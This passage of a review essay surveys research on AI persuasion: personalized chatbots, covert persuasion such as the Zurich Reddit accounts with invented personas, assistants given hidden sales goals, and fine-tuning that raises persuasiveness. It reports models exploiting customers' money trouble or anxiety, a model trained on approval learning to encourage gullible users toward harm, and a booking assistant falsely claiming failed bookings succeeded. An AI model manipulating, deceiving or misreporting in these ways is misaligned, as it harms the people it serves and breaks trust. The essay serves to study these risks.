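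A study of AI advice offers a better way to test whether an assistant that remembers its user is more persuasive. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days. Some used a version that drew on their previous conversations, some a version with their answers to an initial survey, and others a version with no personal data. Personalization changed how people sought advice and shared information. The model wasn't instructed to change anyone's mind, but researchers could repeat the study with an instruction to persuade in all three versions.

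### Two kinds of covert persuasion

Covert AI persuasion had little effect here, while the Zurich accounts earned deltas for up to 18% of their comments. A delta and a shift on an opinion scale aren't comparable, but there were also reasons to expect a larger effect on Reddit. The original posters had asked for counterarguments, and the AI's whole comment addressed their view. Velez and colleagues' participants had usually come for help with something else, and got a sentence or two on a policy they hadn't asked about.

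The deception also differed, because people on Reddit didn't know they were talking to an AI, while the chatbot's users knew that but not what it was trying to do. Hiding the AI may not matter much for persuasion. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be human was no more persuasive about immigration than one that identified itself as an AI.

The attention people give a reply on r/ChangeMyView is more like the attention they give the overt conversation about UBI than the attention they give the covert asides. The two experiments are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that hidden persuaders do much better with people who want to hear an argument.

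### How much persuasion happens outside studies

Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can now out-persuade even expert humans in studies, but how much this matters outside those studies is disputed. Simon argues that persuading people is the "easy" part and that getting their attention is much harder. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In their surveys of 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people had been made to pay attention. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat to democracy, because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters to talk to one.

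In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. By this account, foreign influence operations have done no better. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached much of an audience, and many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

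The election result is weak evidence. Republicans used AI-generated advertisements rather than the kind of conversation that does so well in studies, and nobody knows how they would have done without the advertisements. A four-point polling error would also hide an effect of one percentage point. The influence operations are better evidence that generating text doesn't create an audience, but OpenAI can report only the ones it finds. The public learned of the Zurich accounts, for example, only because the researchers disclosed them.

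Velez and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for Tadepalli's view, because it measured both how often persuasion reaches people and how it affects them. But the researchers don't consider a small effect harmless. If a chatbot had ten million users who opposed a policy and changed the minds of 1% of them, that would be 100,000 people. A company would probably find it hard to do this unnoticed for long, since outsiders could regularly ask the chatbot the same questions and look for changes in its answers.

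Some people also talk to persuasive chatbots willingly. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that sound like candidates, hold personalized text conversations with thousands of voters at once, and record what each voter wants so that later messages can use it. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters responded to such a bot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations for every million people texted. If these had the same effect as the overt conversation about UBI, roughly 350 to 700 people would change their minds, at least for a while. The real number is probably lower, because views about candidates are harder to change and many who reply may already be supporters.

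Conversations that users start themselves may offer more opportunity for persuasion. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked whom or what to vote for. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations. But people who start political conversations are probably more interested in politics than most, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

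In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research group Forethought, Linch (2026) also gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to laboratory results. But Linch treats the Zurich experiment as unusually realistic because its accounts lied so readily, as people using AI for illegitimate persuasion presumably would. Velez and colleagues did not instruct their chatbot to lie or invent a persona, so their result provides little evidence about persuaders that do.

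## What it takes to direct a general model at one person

Velez and colleagues made an ordinary chatbot covertly persuade users by giving it a hidden instruction and one fact about each user, their opinion of universal basic income. Most of the other experiments needed little more. The table compares what each team added to a general-purpose model.

| Who ran the model | Instruction | Facts about the person | How they got the facts | Choice among drafts | Extra training |
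|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Short request for an ad for a type of person | Usually one trait | Questionnaire | None | None |
| Simchon and colleagues | Rewrite an ad for people high or low in openness | One trait | Questionnaire | Kept the pairs that a scoring model rated furthest apart | None |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Act as a persuasion expert and suit the reader | One to nine | Questionnaire | None | None |
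| Salvi and colleagues | Use the facts but never mention them | Six | Questionnaire | None | None |
| Levers study | One of eight persuasion prompts | Opinion and reasons, later nine more facts | Questionnaire | Best of 12 or more, in some versions | Fine-tuning, in some versions |
| Zurich researchers | Challenge the post, with permission to invent a persona | Five | An LLM guessed them from up to 100 posts and comments | Best of 16 | Fine-tuning, in one condition |
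| Velez and colleagues | Bring up a policy and argue one side | Prior opinion | Questionnaire | None | None |

Directing a general model at one person can take little skill or money. Four of the seven teams added only an instruction and some facts about the person, and the Zurich researchers didn't need a questionnaire.

In the largest experiments, aiming a model at one person helped little or not at all, so a campaign could easily target every voter personally and gain almost nothing by it. The additions that took the most work weren't mainly about the individual, since the reward model in Levers helped even without a profile.

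### Persuasion with and without instructions

In all of these experiments, people told the model to persuade. The results show what models can do and how someone could misuse them, but not whether a model would try to manipulate anyone without being asked.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides partial evidence on how much instruction a model needs before it uses manipulative techniques. It reports experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Two thirds of them discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, and the rest read one-sided information cards. One prompt told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Another gave it a hidden goal without saying how to reach it, and told it not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, the model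 used at least one of eight such techniques in 30.3% of its replies under the first prompt and 8.8% under the second.

The model still had a side to argue for, so the 8.8% isn't a rate of unprompted manipulation. But it suggests that a goal can be enough to bring out some of these techniques. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of longer conversations, had a similar result. DeepSeek-V3.2 shifted toward strategies of emotional control when researchers instructed it to secure a particular outcome.

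Using more manipulative techniques didn't reliably make Gemini more persuasive. On public policy, both prompts beat the information cards and did not differ significantly from each other. The manipulative prompt did better on one of the two belief measures in finance and on both in health.

Under a broad definition of persuasion, models also persuade when they have no goal. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth (2026) found persuasive strategies in virtually all of the everyday advice conversations studied. Most of these strategies were appeals to logic or numbers, which many people want from an adviser. Conversations about mental health contained more appeals to emotion.

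An older experiment gives stronger evidence that a model can learn to single people out by itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train on thumbs-up ratings. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but encouragement was rewarded by some whose descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize them from their backgrounds and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

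The model learned to target these users without being told to, because doing so earned better ratings. The behavior was hard to detect. When such users made up 2% of those in training, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in only some scenarios. A booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking.

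In this deliberately artificial setup, other language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behavior. In the therapy scenario, the model mostly approved of what users already wanted, which is closer to flattery than to changing someone's mind. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeting, but not how often this happens in real products or how much it would influence real people.

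### Training a model to persuade

Harmless-looking training can also lead a model to try to persuade people without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about a thousand arguments about uncontroversial subjects, leaving out any that were deceptive. They then had it respond to simulated users who doubted certain claims, without telling it to persuade them. The model argued for conspiracy theories in 59% of cases, up from 23% before the training. For plainly harmful claims, the share rose from 0% to 4%, and for controversial ones it hardly changed. The researchers tested only one small model this way, and they measured how often it tried to persuade, not whether it succeeded.

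Dalmiere and colleagues used the same collection of arguments to test how training affects persuasiveness. In their October 2026 study, 835 Americans each read texts on ten political issues, all personalized except the neutral ones. Three of the five groups read texts written by versions of a small Llama model, each with one more stage of training than the one before.

| Text | Average change in attitude |
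|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Llama trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments produced a significant gain (P = 0.006). The final stage, preference optimization, had no detectable effect. It reused arguments from the previous stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

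The small model trained on persuasive arguments also beat GPT-4 by 0.12 points (interval of about 0.07 to 0.17, roughly calculated from the published figures). This fits the Levers study's results for small models, but the fine-tuned model on r/ChangeMyView did worse than the generic condition.

Dalmiere and colleagues' results warrant caution. Every trained version had first learned from conspiracy websites, so the study can't show what persuasion training does to an ordinary model. It also wasn't preregistered, and some of its figures are hard to reconcile. For example, a supplementary analysis puts GPT-4 0.13 points ahead of the neutral text for people with typical starting attitudes, but the two averages in the table are almost identical.

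### Hidden goals and hidden signals

A business can give its customer-service assistant a goal that customers never see. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how 15 models behave with such a goal. They wrote 540 everyday decisions with two options each, recorded which option a model recommended without a goal, and then told it to get the customer to take the other one. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it began its pitch with "Considering how tight things are right now".

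The researchers wanted to know whether models used such disclosures against people. They wrote each customer's message in two versions that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then counted the replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure to take the business's option, and calculated

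targeting effect = (rate with the goal − rate without it, for vulnerable customers) − (the same difference for the other customers)

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the business's option, and 12 exploited anxiety or money trouble to do it. Among the nine open models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for money trouble and 6.7 for anxiety. Models used customers' lack of knowledge less often than customers' expertise, and it made no difference whether customers had anyone to talk to.

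Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how readily a general model can target an individual. The assistants used a personal fact the customer mentioned, even though nobody had given them a profile or told them to look for weaknesses. But the customers were scripted, so the study could measure only what the assistants wrote, not whether it would have changed anyone's decision.

It would also be hard to prove from a conversation that a business was behind the pitch. Two people judged 50 replies from tests in which the model was instructed to hide its goal. One correctly identified whether there had been a goal in 56% of cases, and the other in 66%. Guessing would be right about half the time.

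In a related experiment with real people, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 participants ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. For some participants, the model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as making them depend on it or spend more. For others it had a well-meaning one, and a third group got neutral advice. In each group, half of the versions of the model had a detailed profile of the person, including personality, moral values and life goals.

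People whose adviser had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the belief the adviser promoted (odds ratio 2.01). Shen and colleagues don't specify the comparison group. If that group's adviser had a well-meaning incentive, part of the gap could come from the group moving the other way.

The design was well suited to measuring the personalization effect, but the researchers report no test of whether the profiles changed beliefs. They asked four models to read the conversations and predict how far each person's belief had moved. Adding the person's profile clearly improved the predictions of only one model. This may help explain why profiles add so little to persuasion. A model that can't use a profile to predict how someone responded to a conversation will probably struggle to use it to choose the right argument. The two tasks differ somewhat, though, because the models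 predicted the size of a change and not which argument would work best.

Personal data can also come from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which the chatbot argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Participants learned only after the second conversation that the chatbot could read these signals.

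While the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position 25 times out of 47 with the signals and 12 times out of 46 without them.

These are very large effects for this field, and I doubt that they are mainly due to the signals. The researchers always added the measurements and the instructions to adapt together. To separate the two, they would have needed a group whose chatbot had the same instructions but meaningless measurements. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, with a question mark in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without them. In the Levers study, drawing people out was less persuasive than arguing, so this change of style might account for some of the difference.

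After people learned about the sensing, its advantage in the ratings shrank to 0.33 points. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the conversations could have caused this drop, because the last two always came after the disclosure.

### Refusals, accuracy and labels

A general model can be used to persuade someone only if it doesn't refuse the task. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie, raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while the decrease stayed about the same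 at 11.0.

Some of this drop came from the 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o, under the accuracy instruction, failed to argue for the theory, often because it set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before. Its remaining effect seems to have come largely from selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which is difficult for a fact-checker to catch.

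Newer models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly followed instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory only 21% of the time, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was assigned to mislead. Jiang and colleagues found similar restraint when they gave models hidden sales goals, which GPT-6.1 Sol pushed in no more than 2.1% of replies. These results show that developers can build such restraint into a capable model, but that many have not.

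An instruction to be accurate protects people only if the model's operator includes it. Restraint built into the model is better protection against dishonest operators, at least those who use that model. Neither would do much to limit persuasion on a subject such as universal basic income, where a model can make a truthful case for either side.

Corrections also worked. Costello and colleagues told people that the model had misled them, then used another copy of it to rebut the false claims, and belief fell below its starting level. But the correction came straight after the conversation. Users of r/ChangeMyView learned about the Zurich accounts weeks or months after reading their comments, and people targeted by a real campaign might never find out.

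The same experiments suggest that demographic data is a poor guide to who is easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, and frequent AI users changed theirs less. The researchers found no reliable link between belief change and politics, religiosity, race or age, the kinds of facts most operators in the table gave their models.

Labels that identify a message as AI-written seem to do little to reduce its persuasive effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1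 points compared with no label, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so it is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the effect. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention or doubt doesn't explain the result.

Earlier studies had mixed results. In research covered by Noels and colleagues, people judged the same arguments to be less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions about the policies rather than judgments of the arguments, so the results don't conflict. People may think less of a message when they know an AI wrote it and still be influenced by what it says.

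Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people have firm views, and their messages relied on evidence and expert opinion. A label might matter more for a personal story, which loses its force if the speaker doesn't exist. None of the messages were personalized, and the label identified only the author. Carrella and colleagues did test warnings about tailoring, but these didn't remove the advantage of tailored ads either.
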